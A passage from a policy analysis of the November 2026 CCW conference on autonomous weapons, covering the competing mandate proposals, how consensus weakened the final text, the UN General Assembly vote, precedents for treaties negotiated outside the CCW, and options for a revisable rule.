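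Letting each government review its own rule does not work well either. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. It dropped the deadline in November 2017, about a year before the rule would have forced it to stop using weapons it could not yet fully replace.

### What the November conference decided

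When the CCW's parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026, they had to choose what kind of text to work on and how long to spend on it. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a binding protocol within a year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair one of the conference's committees, proposed two years (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States proposed a five-year mandate for a non-binding text.

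| Proposal | Text to produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

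The United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding text more easily than a treaty as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it at once without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven states replied that the group should settle the remaining questions while negotiating, instead of repeating the same discussion.

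Most of the countries present wanted a binding text, but a single objection was enough to stop them. Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported such a text or were open to negotiating one. Løvold, who favours a treaty and writes for a Lex International newsletter, describes the last night of negotiations in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Supporters of a treaty first gave up a plain "protocol" and accepted an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding provisions but be presumed to be a protocol. They then gave up that presumption. Under the draft at about two in the morning on 21 November, the group was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft said "elaborate"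 instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the other phrase.

The group must write an instrument by consensus without assuming that it will be binding. It will consider how existing law applies, what measures would help states follow it, and whether the law needs to be codified or developed. In 2028 it will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. It next meets on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027, and its chair will report on progress to the parties that November.

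This is some progress, because the 2023 mandate was only for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), whereas the new one is for the instrument itself. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Perhaps the fairest verdict came from a diplomat whose country wanted new law, who told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (*States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026).

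### The vote in New York and talks elsewhere

On 29 October, three weeks before the conference, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a resolution that, as Løvold reported, urged the CCW to start negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. 163 states voted in favour, five voted against (the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea), and nine abstained, including China. The resolution did not specify that the instrument should be binding, so the vote shows very broad support for negotiating but not how many of the 163 would accept a treaty.

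Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the present framework. States have done this before, when they could not agree within the CCW on something most of them wanted. After states adopted a weak protocol on mines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban, and they finished it in less than a year. When the 2006 review conference failed to adopt a mandate on cluster munitions, Norway began separate talks that produced a treaty in about 18 months. In 2021 UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, said the failure to agree on autonomous weapons resembled the conditions that had led to both treaties.

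Talks outside the CCW could produce stricter and clearer rules, because no single state could veto them. They could also set up a body that changes an annex by majority vote. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the main opponents would almost certainly stay out. 日本時事新聞 points out that Japan could then be bound while Russia, China and North Korea were not. A CCW protocol would also legally bind only the parties that chose to accept it, but the large military powers would at least have agreed to its wording.

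The mine ban suggests that a treaty without those powers can still change what many armies do. Its members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and exports almost stopped. It also shows that such a treaty depends heavily on its members feeling safe, since the five countries that left all border Russia or Belarus. Governments might be less willing to give up autonomous weapons than mines, because jamming gives them a reason to want such weapons in the first days of a war.

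### Room for a rule that can change

The November mandate lets the group write a rule that states can revise, because it leaves both the content and the legal form open. The group could draft a short protocol with a fixed duty and an annex of exemptions, or a non-binding guide that governments update every few years. The United States argues that binding texts are hard to revise. That is true of most CCW protocols, but the chemical weapons treaty avoids much of the problem by making its annexes easier to change. A non-binding text would be even easier to revise, but a government could ignore it once it became inconvenient.

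The CCW's usual process for amending a protocol would suit a fast-changing technology poorly. The parties agreed on their first mines protocol in 1980 and did not amend it until 1996. The new version bound only the states that accepted it, so some parties remained under the old rules. Since then the parties have adopted one more protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003. The ICRC has said the parties need to review the convention against current military technologies and practices, but a review changes little if the parties must then agree to every change by consensus.

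If the group wants a rule that can keep up with changes in the weapons, it will have to write a faster procedure for updating the rule into the text. It could make exemptions expire on a fixed date unless states agreed to renew them, so that one state could not preserve an outdated exemption by objecting to its removal. The United States and Russia would probably object to this during drafting, and under the mandate either of them can block it.
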